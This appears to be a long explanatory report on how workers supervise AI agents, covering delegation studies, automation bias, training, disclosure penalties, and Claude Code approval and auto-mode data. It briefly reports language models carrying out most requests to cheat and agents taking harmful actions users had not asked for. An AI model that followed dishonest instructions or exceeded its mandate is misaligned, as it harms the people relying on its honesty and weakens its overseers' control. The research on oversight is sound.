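The managers in that experiment had no reason to want the errors to go through. At work, a user may benefit from an agent's errors and can find it convenient not to know about them. Suppose the analyst's manager wants no unmatched invoices left by Friday. She could tell the agent to get the number down to zero, and the agent might do so by ignoring missing delivery records, which she would probably never have explicitly told it to do.

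*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied whether people use vague instructions in this way. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and had to report the numbers. They earned one US cent for each reported 1, two cents for each 2, and so on up to six cents. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes paid 60.

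In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. The researchers varied how people instructed the program.

| How the participant reported | What cheating required | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Without a machine | Reporting a false number | About 95% |
| By writing rules | Telling the machine to report a false number for a particular roll | About 75% |
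| By choosing training data | Picking example data in which some or all reports were too high | About 50% |
| By setting a goal | Turning a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The less precisely people had to describe the lie, the more of them were willing to have the machine report it. Köbis and colleagues explain this by saying that vaguer instructions make cheating feel less wrong. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" can hardly avoid seeing herself as a liar, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that the machine chose the numbers. In a second study of 801 people, those in the three machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar.

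The way the researchers counted may exaggerate the gap. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have been counted as honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the rate the researchers observed. However, the main results held when they analysed the numbers people reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, and when they changed the wording on the dial.

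Office workers usually give an agent written instructions, which Köbis and colleagues tested separately. When 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the writers' own account, which is close to the rate for explicit rules. Köbis and colleagues found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. In a further experiment, participants reported earnings subject to a 35% tax for the Red Cross. On average, they instructed human agents to declare 85% of the income and machines to declare 83%. The dial result therefore does not show that 85% of employees would cheat through an agent.

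Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although they lost money by refusing. Language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, so current rates may differ. Still, a human assistant may refuse a manager's dishonest order, and an employer who replaces the assistant with an AI agent may lose that safeguard without noticing.

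The best remedy in these experiments was to end the user's instruction with an explicit prohibition of the particular lie, which worked better than general reminders about fairness and integrity. An employer could add such prohibitions automatically, for example by telling the invoice agent never to match an invoice without a delivery record. But someone would have to think of each prohibition first, which Köbis and colleagues consider hard to do on a large scale.

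Delegation made people behave selfishly before AI agents were common. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which people chose human agents to divide money for them and tended to pick those who would give the least away. The paper's own experiment, as its title indicates, found that delegating to artificial agents can make people more cooperative. The effect presumably depends on what the person stands to gain and how the agent takes instructions.

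In the die-roll task, the stakes were a few cents and nobody had to justify their instructions to a superior, so the experiments do not show how much accountability would reduce cheating at work. They do suggest that a manager should ask what the user told the agent to do and which methods she ruled out. A manager who looks only at the result, and asks whether the user ordered anything improper, will excuse a user who gave the agent a target and no limits. Köbis and colleagues note that delegation to a machine may leave more evidence than delegation to a person, and a saved instruction would help the manager answer both questions.

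### Answering for the check or for the result

With the tool label, managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment accepted 59% of the accountability for the documents on average, but still missed 59% of the errors. Persuading them to accept full accountability might have given their employer someone to blame for each error without helping them find many more.

Judging users by results can discourage some from checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a theoretical paper from 2026, models a worker who decides how much to delegate and how much to verify while her employer judges her by outcomes. In the model, small differences in the ability to verify can lead to sharply different behaviour. AI benefits workers who verify reliably, while others delegate too much and check less, even though they act rationally and have no automation bias.

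The invoice example helps explain why. With a 2% chance of a $5,000 error, a user who bears the whole loss gains from a $30 check only if she has more than a 30% chance of finding the error. An analyst with a 31% chance would check every invoice and a colleague with a 29% chance would check none, although they are almost equally skilled.

Asking users how they checked may work better. Wiles and colleagues cite Lerner and Tetlock's finding that people examine information more thoroughly when they expect someone to evaluate their judgement. That is a better reason to ask the analyst which invoices she compared and why she chose them than to remind her that her name is on the payment. The results from the pilots suggest that even this may have little effect on people who already expect to be questioned.

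Wiles and colleagues recommend that each agent have a human owner who answers for its work, with minimum standards for review and rules against relying on a second review instead of doing one's own. They did not test these measures. If an owner is named, the manager knows whom to question, and it could stop people from blaming the agent. But if the owner has 200 documents to approve and four minutes for each, naming her only puts her in the moral crumple zone, where she will be blamed for errors she had little chance of catching.

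An employer that plants errors in its agent's outputs could also ask reviewers whether they want a second opinion, and compare their answers with the errors they found. A reviewer who misses errors but asks for help probably needs more time or training, and is less of a risk than one who misses as many and is sure the work is correct.

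## Experiments on training, warnings and disclosure

Reviewers who miss planted errors may need training, but courses vary. Some explain how language models work and where they go wrong. Some let people practise catching the system's actual failures. Others maintain people's skills in the job the agent has taken over, so that they can still recognise a correct result. Singapore's framework recommends some of each. Researchers have tested all three in experiments, mostly with students, doctors and programmers, and practice at catching failures produced the clearest drop in missed errors.

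### Lessons about how AI works

Doctors trained to use AI still made less accurate diagnoses when its advice contained errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half were offered the model's normal recommendations, and half were offered recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the cases. Average accuracy was 84.9% with the normal advice and 73.3% with the faulty advice. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI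 steers clinicians wrong*.

Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the results cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse with the same errors. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT. Some doctors may have given up a correct diagnosis because of the faulty advice, while others may have been wrong from the start and missed only the help that good advice would have given them. Still, an employer should not expect a one-hour video to protect staff better than the 20-hour course protected these doctors.

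*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) compared 141 people who did an exercise called LLMimic, in which they learned how a language model works by playing the part of one, with a control group of 133. Those who did the exercise then rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in the control group, a gap of more than half a standard deviation. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, perhaps because both had read about AI's limitations. Neither measure tested whether the training made people better at finding errors.

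Training people to write better instructions can improve an AI's output before anyone checks it. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) gave 60 people ranking problems about survival, which they first solved alone and then discussed with an AI assistant. When a person's own ranking contained mistakes, the assistant tended to adopt them, and the final answers were worse. Participants then took either a general course in prompting or one focused on this tendency to agree with the user. Training reduced the direct copying of wrong rankings, but users' errors still appeared in the assistant's answers. An analyst who asks her agent to confirm that two invoices are separate may have the same problem, so it is probably safer for her to ask for the evidence on both sides.

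### Practice on the system's failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared warning people that an automated aid could fail with also letting them experience some failures. The researchers had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and later excluded one who had not followed the procedure. The aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for one group but missed two of ten faults for the other. The experimenter gave the second group feedback after each 20-minute unit to make sure they knew about the misses.

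In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard that the aid could fail, 80% also missed the tenth fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such misses in training. The groups were tiny, and the percentages probably represent eight of ten students and two of eleven, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

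When the aid missed another fault a little later, the gap had almost closed. Only 22% of the students who had just heard about failures overlooked this one, so a single real failure had apparently taught them what the others had learned in training. The double payment has presumably taught the invoice analyst the same lesson, but the advantage of training is that the first failure does no harm.

The practice helped only with the kind of failure the students had experienced. For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, which it had never done in training. About three-quarters of the students carried out the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. One in five of those students had looked up all the information that proved the diagnosis wrong. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues describe, had the opposite result. Students who had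 seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check more when the aid raised no alarm. An analyst who has practised only on bad matches that her agent flags may therefore still miss invoices it does not flag.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and likewise found that failures affected people more strongly than good experiences. However, the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as beginners. The two findings are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated, since nearly a fifth of the students with practice still missed the fault. The review also finds that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. An analyst may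 catch fewer errors at her desk, with email arriving, than in a quiet training room.

Language models fail in more varied ways than the spacecraft aid, so it is harder to prepare people for them. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined why earlier attempts to teach people a model's failure patterns had not fully succeeded. They found that such patterns exist, but that automated methods for finding them need to improve. In their user study, the teaching improved results on a measure they devised, but not the combined accuracy of the person and the model. An employer has an easier task, because it needs the failure patterns of only one agent doing one job, and its own corrections will already reveal many of them.

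People who see many failures may also stop using a system that is worth using. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people produce diagrams with an AI that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The more errors people saw, the less they used the AI. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Using the AI less is sensible if it fails half the time, but it is a different skill from recognising which diagrams are wrong. A good test of training therefore has to count both the errors people catch and the correct results they reject.

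### Practice of the job itself

Early research on AI at work mostly measured output. For example, Dell'Acqua and others found in 2023 that consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites that result but examines what people learn while an assistant does part of the work.

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, covering concepts, reading code and finding bugs. The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% and those without it 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The largest gap was on the questions about finding bugs, the skill a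 person needs most when checking an agent's code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

The assistant did not save programmers a significant amount of time on average, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, and four of the 26 without it did not. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and found that the programmers used the assistant in very different ways.

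| How the programmer used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions and ended by delegating everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
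| Had it repeatedly find bugs or confirm that the code was right | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are very small, and because the programmers chose their own way of working, those who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with. The experiment also used a chat assistant rather than an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because users who do not have to compose questions have less reason to think about the task, but they did not test this.

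Other trials disagree about whether AI harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an assistant raised their scores on later tests taken without AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained were mainly those who had asked for explanations. People who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, assistance improved people's immediate results but made their later unaided work worse, mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. What people ask the AI to do may therefore matter more than whether they have it, although both comparisons again depend on how participants chose to use it.

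All of these trials tested how people learn something new. They support letting a junior analyst reconcile invoices by hand before she supervises an agent that does so. They give much weaker support for regular practice by an analyst with ten years' experience, because none measured how fast an established skill fades or how much practice would maintain it.

Employees told to practice without AI may use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it. In a second pilot with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers solved the problem by switching recruitment platforms and recording participants' screens.

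### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

Most chatbots carry a short warning that they can be wrong. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's warning on 186 medical students. Students chose between two diagnoses in each of three ambiguous cases, then read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis. Those who saw the warning changed their answer 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

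The paper's title overstates its evidence. Students in both groups rarely followed ChatGPT's advice, so the warning could reduce their reliance only slightly. The result is also too imprecise to distinguish a warning that halves the odds of following the advice from one that more than doubles them. Because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, the trial can't show whether the students who changed their minds were making a mistake.

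*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a reminder to verify advice with two other methods in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They answered each question alone, saw advice from a language model, and then answered again. The researchers deliberately made much of the advice wrong. One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with the reminder. A third saw red and pink highlights on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. A fourth saw the model's reasoning without its final answer and had to work out that answer themselves.

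Bo and colleagues wanted people to follow good advice and ignore bad advice, which they summarised in a ratio:

appropriate reliance = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed

Someone who follows 60% of the good advice and 30% of the bad has a ratio of 2, while someone who follows both equally often has a ratio of 1. Someone who follows 20% of the good advice and 10% of the bad also has a ratio of 2 but ignores most of the good advice, so the two percentages matter as well as the ratio.

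On the logic questions, only the simple reminder significantly improved the ratio. The highlights and the hidden answers made people ignore more bad advice. People also seemed to ignore more good advice with these methods, but that change was not statistically significant. On the bean-counting task, no method improved the ratio. None of the methods significantly improved people's final answers on either task.

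A reminder can therefore help in some conditions, at least for a while, but each participant saw it only four times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a notice that never changes, as they do with repeated false alarms. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises a similar concern, since AI systems attach the same disclaimer to many kinds of answer. An analyst who has seen a notice on several thousand correct matches has learned that it doesn't help her judge whether the next one is correct.

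### Signals about the case at hand

A warning is more useful if it appears on the answers that are likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI, tested such a warning. As in the trial in Pakistan, the doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose recommendations for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating supplied by three other language models. The doctors with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly be from about one point to 14.

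The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the general accuracy figure and how much from the traffic light. The traffic light probably mattered more, because it pointed to particular cases. It also worked as a second check by other models, which fails when all the models make the same mistake. An invoice agent could have a similar light, controlled by a simple check for duplicates.

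Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance with interface changes that made people think before accepting a suggestion. Everyone in the experiments by Kıyak and Bo answered first, so those experiments cannot confirm that doing so helps. But even after answering first, people in the bean-counting task still moved at least slightly towards the model's number about 80% of the time when it differed noticeably from their own. For the analyst, deciding first would mean doing most of the reconciliation herself, so it suits a sample of invoices better than the whole batch.

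Reviewers of an agent's work have to check a long series of steps as well as a single answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. People using the usual detailed display of the agent's steps missed small errors that had serious effects. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were no more accurate overall. An employer who relied on reviewers' opinions of the new display would therefore have overestimated its benefits.

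### The cost of admitting to AI help

Users also have to decide what to tell the people who receive their work. Disclosing the use of AI can help a client or colleague decide how to check the work, but it may also reduce their trust in the user. *The transparency dilemma*, a paper by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than people who did not. The loss of trust persisted when the researchers changed the wording of the disclosure, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

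The experiments involved more than 5,000 people, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after learning that they had used AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop mainly to a loss of legitimacy, because people still expect human effort in this kind of work and see AI help as a departure from it.

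Other researchers have found similar penalties. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people, which found that workers expect and receive worse evaluations for using AI. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI, although the code was identical. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, so requiring everyone to disclose AI use could harm these employees more than others.

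*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports that trust fell most when somebody else revealed that a person had used AI, more than when the person disclosed it. But a user who expects not to be found out may still prefer to keep quiet. Suppose, for illustration, that disclosure lowers a client's trust in a consultant by 20 points and exposure lowers it by 40. The expected loss of trust is then smaller if the consultant stays silent, as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. Few clients can tell confidently that a report came from an agent, so the consultant may reasonably believe that the chance is much lower.

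*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found in interviews and surveys that freelancers often mention using AI only when a client asks, because they assume the client can already tell. Clients are much less sure they can tell, and want to be told up front. Many clients have no clear policy on AI, so freelancers have to guess what the client wants, and often guess wrong.

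Visibility can also change how people use AI. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers to sort images with AI recommendations. The workers hoped an evaluator's feedback would get their contracts extended. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often and did the job worse. Likewise, if employers follow the advice to track how often staff reject an agent's actions, staff who know about the tracking may reject some correct results to look careful.

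These penalties also give users a reason not to report an agent's mistakes. If the analyst reports that the agent misread a reference number, she also reveals how much of her work the agent does. None of these experiments measured whether people report fewer errors for this reason, but this seems likely where managers treat AI use as a sign of laziness. The employer would then lose the information it needs to warn other users and keep its training up to date.

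Schilke and Reimann describe three policies for an employer: voluntary disclosure, compulsory disclosure with enforcement, and a culture in which using AI is normal. If the employer supplies the agent, the software could add a disclosure label automatically, so employees would not have to decide whether to disclose. This would not necessarily prevent the loss of trust, since compulsory disclosure also reduced trust. But if every report in a department had the same label, the label could not make one colleague look worse than another.

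The amount of detail may also matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, 40 people read news articles with no AI label, a one-line label or a detailed one. Only the detailed label lowered their trust, but both labels made them check sources more often. If the same is true in offices, a short note such as "an agent matched these invoices" could make a reader more careful without damaging the analyst's reputation. Such a note would leave out what the analyst checked, but she could keep that information in the file for anyone who asks.

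### A training session for the invoice analyst

The session below combines the parts of this research that seem most useful to the analyst. All its figures are invented.

She begins with a test on 40 invoices that the agent has processed, with the purchase orders and delivery records already open beside them. At two minutes per invoice, this takes an hour and 20 minutes. Thirty of the invoices are in order and ten contain errors, but she does not know how many there are. There are five kinds of error:

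- The same invoice appears twice with slightly different reference numbers.
- The supplier has charged for more goods than it delivered.
- The agent has entered the invoice under another supplier with a similar name.
- There is no delivery record.
- The agent has used a wrong balance left over from an earlier mistake.

Each kind appears twice. In one case, the agent flags the invoice but recommends the wrong action. In the other, it flags nothing. The experiments with the spacecraft simulation suggest that she needs practice with both. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) distinguishes among errors that a user can still catch in the output, errors that the agent carries into later steps, and errors that have already left the system. One of the duplicate invoices in the test is therefore marked as paid. It is too late to hold the payment, so the correct response is to contact the supplier.

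The trainer then opens the document that would have revealed each error the analyst missed. Watching how the analyst reads also helps. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who worked with a language model that gave them plausible false information. The people it misled least first made sure they understood the task and then looked closely at particular passages, while those it misled most tended to skip that step and copy whole paragraphs. If the analyst reads only the agent's summary, the trainer can show her which two fields to compare. The analyst then reconciles one supplier's invoices by hand and practises on ten more, recording her own decision before the agent's recommendation appears.

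A second test uses 40 new invoices with the same kinds of error. A few months later, the provider updates the agent, and she takes a third test before anyone retrains her. The updated agent reads reference numbers better but sometimes treats a credit note, which reduces what the company owes, as an invoice. Five of the ten errors in this test are of this new kind.

| Result | First test | After training | After the agent's update |
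|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Correct invoices questioned | 3 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Share of her queries that found an error | 57% | 57% | 45% |

Training has doubled both the errors she catches and her false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common and how expensive errors are at work. Among 1,000 real invoices, 2% of them wrong, she would catch 16 errors instead of eight and question 196 correct invoices instead of 98. If each query costs $15 of working time, the 98 extra false alarms cost $1,470. If an error costs $5,000, the eight extra catches save $40,000, far more than the false alarms cost. If an error costs only $150, the extra catches save $1,200 and the company loses money.

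The improvement from four to eight could also be luck. If her true chance of catching an error were 60% in both tests, she would improve by four or more about 5% of the time. The employer should therefore judge the course by the results of a whole group. Half the group should take the two sets of invoices in the opposite order, in case one set is easier. Some people should also take both tests before the training, to show how much people improve just by taking a test twice.

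In the third test, she catches four of the five familiar errors but only one of the five involving credit notes. She does worse on credit notes because the agent has changed and she has not yet practised on its new error. A single overall score would make it look as if she had forgotten most of what she learned.

| Part of the session | Support |
|---|---|
| Experiencing failures and getting feedback | An experiment by Bahner and colleagues, with 23 students in a simulation |
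| Including errors with and without a flag | The same experiment and the earlier one by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper |
| Deciding before the recommendation appears | Experiments on other tasks, as reported in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* |
| Reconciling some invoices by hand | Inference from Shen and Tamkin's trial with programmers who were learning a new library |
| Watching how she reads | Inference from the study of 77 people, which observed habits but did not try to change them |
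| Counting false alarms | Inference from Bo and colleagues, who found that measures against bad advice can also reduce the use of good advice |
| Repeating the test after an update | Inference from the finding that practice helps only with the failures people have experienced |

Bahner and colleagues tested their students on the same day they trained them, so it is unknown how long the benefit lasts. The invoice test is also easier than the job in one respect, because a quarter of the invoices are wrong, which gives the employee reason to stay alert. To see how she does when errors are rare, the employer could plant one or two a month in her normal work, with a safeguard that stops the payment if she misses them. The employer should tell staff about this beforehand.

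If she does badly after an update, the employer can restrict the agent straight away and retrain her afterwards. For example, the agent could leave all credit notes for her to enter by hand until she has practised on them.

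## How workers supervise agents in practice

In everyday work, users decide how often to check what their agent is doing. Many agents log when users approve, refuse or interrupt an action, and programmers' tools keep the most detailed logs. These logs record what users clicked but not what they read, so researchers also have to rely on interviews and studies of finished work.

### From approving each step to interrupting

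Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each command or file change unless they told it to stop asking. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of how this supervision changes with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) puts the share at over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

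The higher interruption rate among experienced users does not necessarily mean that they supervise more closely. Users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt the agent to stop a mistake, while those who approve every step can refuse the next one. The rise in automatic approval may also have causes other than growing trust. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted in The Greek Courier, points out that manual approval was the default, so some users may have taken a while to set up the tool the way they wanted. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before they became experienced.

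Interrupting an agent works only if the user is watching and can still stop the action. The longest runs without a stop grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to a copy of the findings in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*. A programmer who notices after ten minutes that the agent has misunderstood her loses ten minutes of its work, but if the invoice analyst notices a wrong payment as it leaves the account, stopping the agent will not bring the money back.

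Anthropic also found that on the most complex tasks the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real users' sessions with coding agents, found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The results are compatible because Anthropic's covers only the most complex tasks. Across ordinary work, users seem to interrupt the agent at least as often as it asks them for clarification.

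Users in *SWE-chat* objected to what the agent had done after about 46% of their prompts. The rate was similar when the agent wrote all the code, but the code users saved from that work introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code written by humans alone. The people and projects may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap came from poor checking. Still, users can object often because a program does not do what they wanted, yet never look for security flaws that don't stop it from working.

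Outsiders have few ways to check what Anthropic reports about its users. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), METR received only summaries and counts, and the sample excluded customers on team and enterprise plans. The study therefore left out the conversations of most interest to employers.

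### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but it could also mean that the agent's requests usually deserve approval.

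The share of requests a user refuses depends on three quantities:

share refused = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the share of requests she should refuse, d is the chance she refuses a bad request, and f is the chance she refuses a good one. The table shows three invented users who each receive 1,000 requests and approve 97% of them.

| User | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Bad requests approved |
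|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully, and the agent seldom errs | 30 | 27 | 3 | 3 |
| Reads little, and the agent errs often | 200 | 27 | 3 | 173 |
| Refuses mostly as a matter of taste | 30 | 4 | 26 | 26 |

An employer who saw only the approval rate could not tell these users apart, although the second let through 173 bad requests and the first only three. The employer could measure d by planting errors, and could check how many real bad requests got through by having a sample reviewed again. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends both, along with records of how often reviewers edited a proposal and whether the screen showed them its consequences. It adds that if approvals are a formality, the agent is in effect working with more autonomy than the firm's policy allows.

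Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous permission requests from a coding agent. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught six that it missed, so the two together would have caught 943.

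The test favoured a feature that Anthropic was promoting. The testers' own files were not at risk, so they may have taken less care than they would at work, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Auto mode also did somewhat worse on real cases. In an earlier test, it let through 17% of 52 actions that Claude had actually attempted and that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic conceded then that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

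Even with the test result, the share of real requests that are dangerous remains uncertain. If real users caught 13.6% of bad requests and refused 3% of all requests, the share could be anywhere from almost none to about 22%, depending on how many refusals were for other reasons. Anthropic's other evidence comes from sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

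The decline after 50 requests matters most for deciding whom to blame. Users average 20 hours a week with Claude Code, according to Anthropic, and a day's work can involve dozens or hundreds of permission requests. If 95 testers in 100 approved a dangerous command after 50 requests, a programmer who does the same is not unusually careless. Her manager could more fairly ask who decided she should approve so many commands one at a time.

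The 97% also excludes every action that no longer needed a person's approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission requests. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that approved some system commands in advance. As with a risk limit for automatic approvals, users who write such a rule should be able to explain it, provided their employer has told them which rules are too broad.

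Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what an agent shows them. Plans come up less often than commands, describe the whole task and are easier to understand. People are also more likely to disagree about a plan, so a rejected plan was not necessarily a bad one. For employers, the contrast with commands suggests asking users to make a few decisions about matters they can judge, and leaving routine commands to automatic checks and firm limits on access.

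### Twice as much to review

Most programmers' work also goes to a colleague for review, and agents have increased the amount to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

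Output roughly doubled, from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using it with how output changed over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output by about 46%. The rest of the increase may reflect other changes at the company. The 46% estimate is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

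The number of pull requests tripled as the company's active workforce grew, but the number of reviewers grew much more slowly, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The share of requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

The table converts these percentages into numbers of pull requests, starting from 100 before the change. The results are approximate.

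| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, so they had not stopped working. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. One would expect this if people have a fixed amount of time for careful review and approve the rest quickly. But some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading.

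The number of pull requests that no second person reviewed rose about ninefold. The developer who gave the agent the task may still have checked the code before submitting it. If so, she has become the only human reviewer, which makes her check more important, but the measure the company chose did not count it.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat. Because output had doubled, however, this small decline meant that each developer's unmerged pull requests rose from about two a month to nearly seven. Reversals per developer also rose, by about 40%, though more slowly than output.

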